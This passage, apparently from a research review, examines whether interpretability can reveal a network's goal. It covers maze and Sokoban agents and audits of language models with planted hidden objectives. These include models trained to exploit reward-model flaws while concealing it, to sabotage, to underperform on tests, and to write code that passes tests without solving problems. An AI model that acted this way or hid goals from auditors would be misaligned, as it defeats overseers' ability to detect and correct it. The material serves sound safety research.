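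They also compared swaps with probes. Probes could detect how two noun phrases were related at nearly every location tested, but swaps showed that this information affected the answer at only a few of them. For the same reason, finding the cheese's location in the maze network's activations with a probe does not show that the mouse is heading for the cheese. It is much better evidence if swapping in the cheese's location from another maze redirects the mouse.

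However, a summary can pass every swap test and still describe the wrong goal. Suppose an analyst takes all the activations from mazes with the cheese in the corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" then predict the same result for every swap, so both could score 100%.

### A restricted translation

A variable in a summary, such as "the sum so far", usually corresponds to a pattern spread over many activations. An analyst therefore needs a translation between the activations and the summary's variables, and can train a small network to find one. The more flexible this translation is, the less evidence a match gives that the summary is accurate.

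Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it, if the translation between them is unrestricted. Their proof assumes that one could list the possible inputs, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, that some setting of each layer produces each possible output, and that the network is big enough for the algorithm to fit. They consider these assumptions reasonable but note that some networks break them.

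The addition network illustrates how this can happen. Suppose it adds the last two numbers first, and an analyst wants to show that it starts by adding the first two. Since the activations are different for every input, a sufficiently flexible translation can recover all three numbers from them and calculate the sum of the first two itself. After a swap, it can set the activations to values that make the network output the required total. Every swap then succeeds, but only because the translation contains the algorithm that the analyst claims to have found in the network.

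Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such translations. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and then picks one. With a flexible translation, it perfectly matched language models that could not do the task because their weights were still random. This result goes further than the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. For a model with 410 million parameters, the match was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

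Such translations can be hard to find. In a simpler task, one of the three algorithms Sutter and colleagues tried never got above about 50% accuracy, and they suspect their translation network was too small.

Most researchers allow only linear translations, which in this experiment amount to rotating or reflecting the activations. The accuracy of these translations rose roughly in line with the 410-million-parameter model's own performance, which suggests that they were detecting something the model had learned. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. Some concepts do not seem to have a linear form in networks. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have been doing part of the task themselves.

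Researchers studying probes ran into the same problem, and one response was to count a probe's description length. Likewise, it seems sensible to count the translation between a summary and the original network as part of the summary's length. Otherwise, three lines of code would count as a short description of the network even if it took another large network to connect the two.

For goals, the theorem means that an unrestricted translation could match the maze agent to either "go to the cheese" or "go to the corner", as long as both predict its moves in the mazes under study. (Ku's matching condition for brains has a similar gap, which Ku tries to close by requiring a compressed and rational algorithm.)

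*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that even these contrived matches count as a network implementing an algorithm, because in principle they would give somebody complete control over it. But the paper adds that not every such match is a good explanation, because a good explanation should predict what the network will do on new inputs, and a translation that has little to do with how the network works probably won't. This seems right, but it means that whether a translation counts as a good explanation depends largely on which new inputs are used to test it.

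### Several summaries that fit

Restricting the translation does not guarantee a single answer. The XOR network with 85 working circuits is an example. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction on that network, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the activations. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways to locate them that passed every swap, including at least one for each algorithm.

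They then widened the network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, and the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

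Some evidence suggests that more realistic models have the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices on which analysts could reasonably differ, and found that this changed the claims about circuits. The circuits functioned differently, so they were not just different descriptions of the same mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns researchers against assuming that a circuit they have found is the only one.

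One response is that a network has a true explanation whether or not anyone can identify it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network's internal steps provide a single ideal explanation, and that a summary is faithful to the extent that it matches those steps at each layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that people who accept this view still need evidence that singles out the true explanation. Choosing the simplest candidate may not help. The paper gives an example in which two minimal explanations are mirror images, so any reason to prefer one is equally a reason to prefer the other.

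Another response is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues mention that classical mechanics has two formulations, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, if several explanations of a network all predict its behaviour and help people control it, any of them may be good enough.

For inferring goals, this second response works only if the explanations agree about the goal. Hundreds of summaries of the maze agent could differ harmlessly about how it finds a path if they all described it as heading for the corner. If some described it as heading for the cheese, the analyst would need to find a maze where the two groups of summaries lead to different predictions. Comparing several summaries could therefore be more informative than refining one, since a disagreement can suggest which test to run.

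### Inputs that nobody used to build the summary

A summary also has to remain correct on inputs that weren't used to build it. This matters especially for goals because the inputs that would distinguish two goals are often missing from the training data, as they were for the maze agent. A summary built from the same data would not distinguish those goals either.

Friedman and colleagues (2024) found that explanations can look faithful on the inputs used to find them and then fail on others, a problem they call interpretability illusions. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites this study and describes the same risk for image networks, where a circuit found using photographs of crocodiles on land may do badly on crocodiles in water or in cartoons. In one of the paper's examples, the circuit that an ordinary method found for the African crocodile included neurons that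 respond to birds.

The flexible translations of Sutter and colleagues also failed in this way. They worked on new sentences that used familiar names, but their accuracy was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. Testing on new inputs can therefore expose a match that the translation itself produced, but only if the inputs differ from the training data in a relevant way, as the sentences with new names did here.

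*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes how to make such a test more demanding. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. The child might do this by judging each pair "same" or "different" and then comparing the two judgments. If so, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the apparent judgment of sameness applied only to faces.

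Some evidence suggests that linear translations can pass tests like this. The paper cites an experiment in which locating a language model's internal variables helped predict its behavior on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. An analyst could similarly replace the cheese with another yellow object and check whether the summary still predicts the mouse's path.

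However, no set of new inputs is complete, because an analyst still has to guess which features of a situation might matter. According to the paper, people also often want to predict what a system will do after further training. A summary that is accurate for the current system on every input might not be accurate after that training.

### Computation outside the description

Wentworth, who proposed retargeting the search, has also asked for a guarantee that no important or dangerous computation bypasses the structures an analyst can interpret. Suppose an analyst correctly identifies the corner as the target of the maze agent's search. If another path through the network turns the mouse towards any cheese it passes, the analyst will still be wrong about where the mouse goes. Something like this could explain why the network that Mini and colleagues studied sometimes goes to the cheese and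 sometimes to the corner.

Interchange interventions do not rule out such a path, because they test the activations that correspond to the summary's variables and the analyst can leave the rest of the network unexplained. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a stricter use of causal abstraction would help, because the full theory requires the analyst to account for all of the network's states and justify any omission on causal grounds.

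The share of a network that a summary covers is a poor measure of whether it preserves the goal. The sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 left 7% of the variance in a layer's activations unexplained, and the computation relevant to the goal might be in that 7%. A small share of the variance can have a large effect, as the J-space does in Claude models.

Redundancy makes omissions harder to notice. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) considers causal tests the strongest available, but objects that methods that treat individual components as the variables of an explanation suffer from overdetermination. This happens when more than one cause is enough to produce the same effect. If two parts of a network can each steer the mouse to the corner, removing just one changes nothing. An analyst might conclude that neither matters, or might describe only one, edit it,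 and find that the mouse still goes to the corner.

Hadad and colleagues have a partial test for completeness. Researchers who isolate a circuit normally fix the activations in the rest of the network at zero, at their averages, or at their values on a few other inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead consider every combination of values that those activations could take on any input in a chosen region. They then use a verifier to prove that none of these combinations changes the circuit's output on a given input by more than a set tolerance.

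The proof does not cover inputs outside the region. If the region includes only small changes to mazes with the cheese in the corner, a network path that becomes active when the cheese is elsewhere would not affect the result.

Wentworth hopes for a more general guarantee based on natural abstractions. If the concepts that people and networks share already summarise all the information that matters at a distance, other concepts would give a network no advantage, so there is little reason to expect important computation to rely on them. This would be a powerful result, but nobody has established the hypothesis it depends on. Wentworth also notes that someone can understand each of 100 parts separately without understanding the system they form, so even a complete list of parts might not be enough.

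### Errors that change the goal

Researchers usually score a summary by how often it agrees with the network, but the wrong summary can score higher. Suppose the maze agent normally heads for the corner but goes to the cheese in one maze out of 10,000, and an analyst has two summaries of it.

| Summary | Agreement with the network | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | Sometimes predicts a different route to the right destination |
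| B | 99.99% | Predicts the corner whenever the mouse is going to the cheese |

Summary B makes a hundredth as many errors, but all of them concern the goal. A better measure would compare the outcomes the network causes with those the summary predicts, and give more weight to differences that matter more. VIPER does something somewhat similar by giving more weight to situations where a bad move would do more harm, but it measures harm by the reward the network was supposed to earn, which may not be its actual goal.

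A less exact summary can even be the better explanation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* argues that part of a system represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the information could be wrong. Suppose a mouse that wants cheese occasionally mistakes a yellow tile for it. A summary that predicts every move might be "go to the cheese, or to a yellow tile in these cases", but by that summary the mouse never makes a mistake. "Go to the cheese" predicts slightly fewer moves, but it lets us count going to the tile as an error, which the mouse might stop making if its eyesight improved. If we required a summary to match every move, we could therefore mistake a network's errors for part of its goal, as happened with the list of exceptions in the chess example.

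That is a reason to tolerate some disagreement, but tolerance is risky when a goal rarely affects behaviour. Agreement on 99.99% of inputs allows 100 errors in every million. A network could pursue a different goal on one input in a million, and the summary could miss it completely while using only a hundredth of that allowance. If such inputs have probability p and an analyst tests n random inputs, then

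chance of seeing at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1/1,000,000 this gives

| Random inputs tested | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |
| 4.6 million | 99% |

The analyst therefore needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of including at least one input that triggers the hidden goal, and must then recognise any such input. A summary that agrees with the network on 99.99% of inputs would be wrong on about 300 of the three million, and only about three of those errors would involve the hidden goal. The calculation also assumes that the samples resemble the inputs the network will receive in use. A goal that depends on something absent from the sample, such as a particular date, would never show up.

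A widely used system would receive such inputs much more often than a tester would see them. If it handled 100 million requests a day, it would act on the hidden goal about 100 times a day.

Describing the network's internals could reveal a rare goal without anyone finding an input that triggers it, but many summarization methods make this less likely. A part of the network that acts on one input in a million will almost always have no effect on a sample of a few thousand, so pruning will probably delete it. An analyst looking for rare goals should perhaps keep the deleted parts and examine them separately.

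More samples or a better summary may not always solve the problem, because theorists have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, hidden behaviour can be made computationally infeasible to detect.

### Stability and guarantees

A summary that changes whenever an analyst replaces a few examples is weak evidence of anything permanent in the network, including a goal. According to Anani and colleagues, earlier work found that a popular method produced markedly different circuits when researchers only paraphrased the prompts. Testing can reveal this instability but can't rule it out. Two works from 2026 instead offer proofs about circuits, whereas the compact proofs described earlier were about accuracy.

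| Guarantee | What may vary | What stays the same | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input robustness (Hadad and colleagues) | The input, within a chosen region | The circuit's output stays close to the network's | Standard image networks from research on verification |
| Patching robustness (Hadad and colleagues) | Activations outside the circuit | The circuit's output on chosen inputs stays close to the network's | The same |
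| Certified circuits (Anani and colleagues) | A few of the examples used to find the circuit | Which certified components are in the circuit | ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ViT-B/16 and GPT-2 Small |

The networks in the last row have roughly 26, 45, 86 and 124 million parameters. They are much larger than the networks in which Méloux and colleagues could check every circuit, but tiny compared with current language models.

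Anani and colleagues can use any existing method for finding circuits. They start with a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, delete each one at random with a fixed probability, and run the method on those that remain. After many repetitions, they certify a component as part of the circuit if a large enough share of the runs included it, and as outside the circuit if a large enough share left it out. They make no claim about the others. With high confidence, the certified decisions would survive any r insertions, deletions or replacements in the original set, where

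r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

Here τ is the share of runs that must agree, and p is the probability of deleting an example. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the guarantee covers five changes. With p = 0.5, it covers none, no matter how closely the runs agree. The method can therefore certify a circuit only if it finds nearly the same one from a small fraction of the examples.

Leaving out the unstable components also improved the circuits. On images unlike those used to find them, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons. In GPT-2 Small, they used up to 80% fewer connections with equal or better accuracy. The circuit for the African crocodile kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped those that respond to birds. These results suggest stability can help a summary remain valid on new inputs, although the proof covers only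 changes to the examples.

The same stability could be unhelpful to someone looking for a goal. Suppose an analyst uses 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the corner and certifies the circuit against five changes. The guarantee covers replacing five of those mazes with ones where the cheese is elsewhere. The five new mazes could reveal the agent's goal, but the certified part of the circuit would stay the same. This kind of certificate shows that a circuit does not depend on a few particular examples, but it does not show whether the examples as a whole could distinguish one goal from another.

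A summary may also need to remain valid when the network changes. Wentworth wants interpretability tools that keep working when developers change a network's architecture or training, or when its concepts shift while it runs. None of the three guarantees covers this, but a developer might at least be able to check whether an old summary still applies.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to test whether two networks work the same way without first explaining how either one works. The method makes variants of each network by altering components that do not affect the task, then compares the activations of all the variants. If the two networks share an explanation, variants from different networks should resemble each other about as much as variants of the same network do. The score runs from 0 to 1, with 0 for networks that are easy to tell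 apart.

The researchers tried this on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sorted the list first, and others looked for duplicates. Different versions of the sorting approach had an average score of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the duplicate-based approach. The method also classified a language model with 2.8 billion parameters as equivalent to one with 160 million on the task of completing sentences about who gave something to whom. An analyst could then study the smaller model and apply the explanation to the larger one.

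This equivalence holds for one task at a time, and agents with similar activations can have different goals. Two maze agents might represent the walls, the cheese and the corner in almost the same way and differ only in which location they pass to the planner. Comparing all their activations could produce a high similarity score, so a developer would still need to test directly whether the goal had changed.

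## Tests on networks whose goals are known

To find out whether a method can recover a network's goal, researchers have to try it on a network whose goal is already known. Some use agents in simple games, where anyone can check a suspected goal by rearranging the board. Others deliberately train a goal into a language model, then ask people or programs that haven't been told the goal to find it.

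### Probing for the cheese

Colognese and Jose define an objective as the criterion an agent uses to select its actions. They compared three maze networks with the same architecture: one that heads for the cheese, one that heads for the top right corner, and one with random weights. They trained probes to read an object's location from each layer's activations. They reasoned that if a network needs the location to choose its moves, the location should still be readable in the middle and later layers, where the choice probably happens.

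They predicted that the cheese would be easier to locate from those layers in the cheese-seeking network than in the other two, and it was. Then they added a red gem to the mazes and predicted that the cheese-seeking network would keep track of the cheese and the mouse but not the gem. This was also right, as the gem was about as hard to locate from this network as from the random one. (Probes found the gem harder to locate than the cheese even in the picture of the maze, which might have explained the result. But the mouse was harder still to locate in the picture, and the later layers tracked it easily.)

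The researchers also acted out how an overseer might use the probes. They recorded the cheese-seeking network's activations as it made a single move, repeated this 1,500 times, and compared the probes' scores for the cheese and the gem. The cheese scored higher, so they correctly predicted that the mouse was heading for it.

Colognese and Jose supplied the list of possible targets, which made the method's task much easier. Even so, its scores did not single out the network that was heading for the corner, because all the networks represented the corner's location. The corner is the goal an overseer would most need to detect, because nobody intended it.

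Colognese and Jose had described a probe's score as a stand-in for mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Nora Belrose pointed out in a comment that this can't be right. A network computes its activations from the picture, so they cannot contain more information about the cheese than the picture does:

I(cheese's location; activations) ≤ I(cheese's location; picture)

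For example, if the cheese is equally likely to be on any of 64 squares, the picture provides log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information about its location, and no layer can provide more. But probe scores for the mouse's location were higher for a later layer than for the picture, which would be impossible if the scores measured mutual information.

Belrose explained that probes measure something closer to usable information, meaning how much a simple model can extract. Colognese and Jose accepted the correction. Their comparisons are still informative because they used the same kinds of probe on networks of the same design. A high score means that the network has encoded the location in a form that is easy to extract. This is a reason to suspect that later layers use the location, but it doesn't prove that they do.

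### Redirecting the mouse

A stronger test is to change the location represented inside the network and watch where the mouse goes. Mini and colleagues did this with the network whose mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

They first looked for a pattern in its choices, using about 5,000 mazes with a square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, and a formula based on three distances was right 82.4%. The straight-line distance from that square to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps. Cheese just behind a wall therefore seems to attract the mouse more than cheese that is the same number of steps away but farther in a straight line.

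About halfway through the network, they found that 11 of the 128 grids of activations track the cheese. To check this, they replaced those grids with the same grids from another maze, an interchange intervention as described earlier. Across 200 mazes, this changed the mouse's most likely move at the separating square in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

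The 40% is not necessarily a poor result, because the same first step can lead to two different places. The 11% is harder to explain, because it should have been close to zero if the grids tracked only the cheese.

Next, they set a single activation in one of these grids to a large positive value. The mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. Places far from the route to the top right corner were harder to steer it to. To measure this, they took the probability of each move along the direct path to a square and calculated

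score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares with the cheese removed, editing one grid gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. The score is a probability per move, so the relative difference grows with the length of the path. If every move had the average probability, the mouse would follow a ten-move path exactly 1.3% of the time in the first case and 2.6% in the second.

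Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. The summary "go where these eleven grids point" would be right often enough to be convincing, but it would miss part of the mechanism.

Another experiment suggests that the network's goals can't each be described by a single strength. Mini and colleagues calculated how the activations change when cheese is added to a maze. Subtracting that change made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it did not make the mouse more likely to go there. When they used a similar change for the corner, adding it made the mouse more drawn to the corner and subtracting it had no effect. A summary that gave each goal a single strength would predict effects in both directions.

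### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. Two groups have studied a type of network called DRC that plays it well. DRC runs its three layers three times before each move, and it learns by reinforcement learning without a built-in world model.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) guessed that a planner would need to represent, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Probes could read both from the network's activations, and did far better than probes given only the board. That comparison deals with much of Belrose's objection, because it measures how much easier the network has made the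 information to read.

The probes' readings formed paths that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The paths became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving. To test whether the agent followed these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations so that the plan took the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, with random edits of similar size for comparison.

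| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's planned route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Random edit for comparison | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's planned route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Random edit for comparison | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits varied a great deal in their effects, but the probes' directions were clearly better, especially in the last layer.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how such a network constructs its plans. They inspected all 96 channels, which are grids of activations laid out like the board, and could label 75 of them. In 59 channels, a high activation on a square means the agent or a box will move in a particular direction from there. They call these path channels, which can be read without a probe.

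The weights that connect the channels carry out a recognisable procedure:

1. The network marks the squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets as possible starts and ends of paths.
2. It extends each path by a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, turning mainly when it can't go straight on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another path can take its place.
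4. Where two directions compete on one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this account by altering the network. For instance, when they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, two equally good paths both stayed active. They also multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, which let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They found the main mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

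No single figure gives the share of the agent's behaviour that the account explains. The closest evidence comes from an experiment that erased what channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so path channels matter more even when the numbers are equal. The account thus covers most of the long-term planning, but 21 channels have no label and the non-path channels still matter somewhat.

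This is the closest anyone has come to carrying out both steps on a trained agent. An analyst who did not know the rules of Sokoban could probably infer from the description that the agent is trying to get boxes to targets, because every box's path runs from the box to a target. The description also showed that the path channels do not represent length, even though each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1 during training. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path usually connects to a target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

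Whether the agent has a goal of finishing quickly therefore depends on what one counts as the goal. The values in its plans contain no evidence of one, but the way it builds the plans has much the same effect in ordinary levels. The mouse that avoids red tiles presents the same difficulty, but here the summary at least showed on which levels the preference would disappear.

### A goal planted in a language model

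Researchers test whether a language model's goals can be found by planting a goal in the model and having others look for it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an auditing game of this kind. One group gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden goal, and four teams who did not know the goal investigated the model.

The goal was to get high scores from reward models, which imitate human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during training. The group made up 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Haiku on documents that presented these flaws as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them, keeping the other five as a test.

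Haiku also exploited flaws it had not been trained to exploit. This is good evidence of a goal, since the only connection between the 52 behaviours is that Haiku had learned that reward models score them highly. A habit of adding chocolate to recipes would not have spread to the other behaviours. Haiku readily revealed its goal at first, so the group also trained it not to.

After a period of open investigation, the teams received one example of Haiku's odd behaviour. They had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three of the four teams succeeded, and only those three had access to Haiku's training data. The key step was finding the few documents about flaws in reward models, after which a team could read the list of flaws or ask Haiku for it.

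The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The team gave Haiku a sentence describing an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the features that became active, and found one for flaws in reward models. Anthropic later found the relevant training documents equally well without looking inside Haiku, by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence. The success is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that sparse autoencoders can extract information a model has learned but does not disclose.

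In another case, the autoencoder did reveal something that searching the data could not. Suppose an auditor wants to know why an omelette recipe written by Haiku includes chocolate. Searching the data for similar text just returns more recipes. But while Haiku writes the recipe, features for flaws in reward models are active among the features for cooking, and switching the reward-model features on and off showed that they help cause Haiku to add the chocolate.

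Questioning the model also yielded some clues. Haiku rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When a team started Haiku's answer with a supposedly private note about what not to mention, Haiku sometimes continued the note by mentioning reward models. It also revealed more when it had to write the user's side of the conversation. Anthropic concluded that the work does not show whether interpretability helps in practice, and warned against drawing strong conclusions from a comparison of only four teams.

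### Automated auditors

Human auditing games are slow and expensive to repeat because a team that has learned the answer can't play the same game again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) introduced AI agents to do similar work. One investigates a model using methods such as chat and data analysis. Another writes tests for particular behaviours, and 88% of its tests measured the intended behaviour. A third holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once, and it found seven of the ten behaviours researchers had planted in test models. Anthropic used the third agent when assessing Claude 4.

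*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tests the methods that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent correctly identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not accuse either of two harmless ones. Sabotage is more like a goal than most planted behaviours are. But the three models were not trained to hide it, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the methods would detect a saboteur that tries to conceal itself.

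The largest comparison of auditing tools is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests and attempts to make users emotionally attached. They planted each behaviour by training the model either on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They also trained the model not to confess, either on answers that reveal nothing or with a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

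An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard. The table shows results across all 56 models.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Many automatically written openings for the model to continue as plain text | No | 58.0% |
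| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's side | No | 53.2% |
| Many answers with the first words supplied | No | 51.6% |
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best methods all got the model to write in unusual situations, and all needed a second model to produce varied prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the methods worked no better than ordinary chat.

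Whether the internal tools helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. The next table shows the average effect of five such tools, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, relative to ordinary chat.

| Behaviour planted with | Trained not to confess by | Effect of internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Example answers | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Example answers | +0.9 points |
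| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Even in the first row, internal tools averaged only 46.9%, while continuing plain text reached 86.6%. Internal tools did have individual successes. The investigator found a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it found the bias in 15 attempts with each of two methods that use no internals.

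Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence and the investigator failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. This is a general problem with inferring goals from summaries, because even with an accurate list of what a model represents, the analyst still has to think of the goal.

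Internal tools have done better in some smaller comparisons. Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on models with planted secrets. The oracles beat the other internal tools on all three tasks, and on two they matched or beat the best method that did not use internals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors without access to internals could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests. Questioning a model is of limited use when auditors are investigating whether it tends to perform misleadingly.

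### When the model's explanation is wrong

A tool that examines a model's internals may appear useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by deciding in advance how honest each model's explanations would be. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, each to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule that used between one and four of ten facts. In one scenario, a model might violate a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70.

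Some of the models learned to explain their real rule, some learned no explanation, and some learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different facts. An auditor saw ten of a model's answers, sometimes with the output of one internal tool, and wrote the rule in English. Another language model used only this rule to predict the remaining answers. This resembles the two steps, with the rule as the summary, except that the second step predicts behaviour instead of inferring a goal.

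When the network's explanations were honest, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool that examines its internals. When they were missing or false, gradient-based tools, which measure how much each fact affects the answer, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can add. Suppose an auditor already has a model's sample answers, its explanation and the new question. Then

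largest possible gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

where I is the information, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), that the tool's output adds about the model's answer. If the tool adds nothing new, the gain is zero, however interesting its output looks. If it adds 0.005 nats, the gain is at most √0.0025 = 0.05, or five percentage points. The limit applies to a perfect auditor, so a real one may gain less.

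Their explanation is that the weak tools mostly reflected which facts were in the question and the values of those facts. The gradient tools reflected which facts the model's decision depended on. The maze experiments show the same difference between probes, which detect what information is present, and edits, which test what the network's behavior depends on.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested internal tools on odd behaviour that arose in ordinary models. Their system, CHIVE, collects a model's answers to many prompts, picks out something unexpected, and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, 26 of 30 answers from Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function. When CHIVE renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only one of 30 answers contained the mistake.

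The researchers then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, an original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. The predictor could consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None of these tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The tools still didn't help after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used each one.

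AuditBench's investigator was one of Anthropic's smaller models. The CHIVE result is a reason to doubt that a more capable one would make better use of internal tools. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the thing being edited and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

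Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read activations but not change them, because changing them could come close to running the experiment. This made the test harder for the tools, since it ruled out switching features on and off, as Anthropic did with the omelette. The predictor also started with a specific suspected cause to judge, so the test does not measure whether a tool can suggest one that nobody had thought of. Most of these behaviours are mistakes or quirks, so a tool that can't explain them might still detect a goal that affects a model's behaviour everywhere.

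### How far planted goals resemble real ones

The table compares the main tests by what the testers had to work with.

| Test | Summary made first | What the testers already knew | Origin of the goal or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze probes | No | The possible targets | Ordinary training |
| Maze edits | Only of the grids that track the cheese | That the cheese and the corner both mattered | Ordinary training |
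| Sokoban, Bush and colleagues | Only of planned moves and pushes | The rules and what a planner would need | Ordinary training |
| Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues | Yes, of most of the network | The rules and the reward | Ordinary training |
| Anthropic's auditing game | Lists of active features, for teams that used them | That something was wrong, and later one example | Planted |
| Activation oracles | No, the oracle answers directly | That there was a secret | Planted |
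| AuditBench | Not for the most successful methods | That there was a hidden behaviour | Planted |
| Pando | Yes, a written rule | The ten facts that might matter | Planted |
| CHIVE | Features or descriptions of chosen activations | The behaviour and a suspected cause | Ordinary training, but rarely a goal |

The tests on goals from ordinary training all used small agents in games, with a short list of possible goals. The tests on large models mostly used planted behaviours, and there are several reasons to think these are easier to find than a goal that training produced by accident.

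A planted goal leaves evidence in the training data. Teams in Anthropic's game won by finding the documents that had planted the goal, but Anthropic does not expect real cases to come with a small set of documents that explains everything. The way goals were planted probably also helped in AuditBench, where having the model continue plain text worked best on models trained with documents, since a model trained on thousands of descriptions of its own behaviour is likely to produce more of them.

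Planting a goal also changes a model in an unusually concentrated way. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training alters a small, easily interpreted part of a model's representations. A goal that formed gradually throughout training could be spread much more widely.

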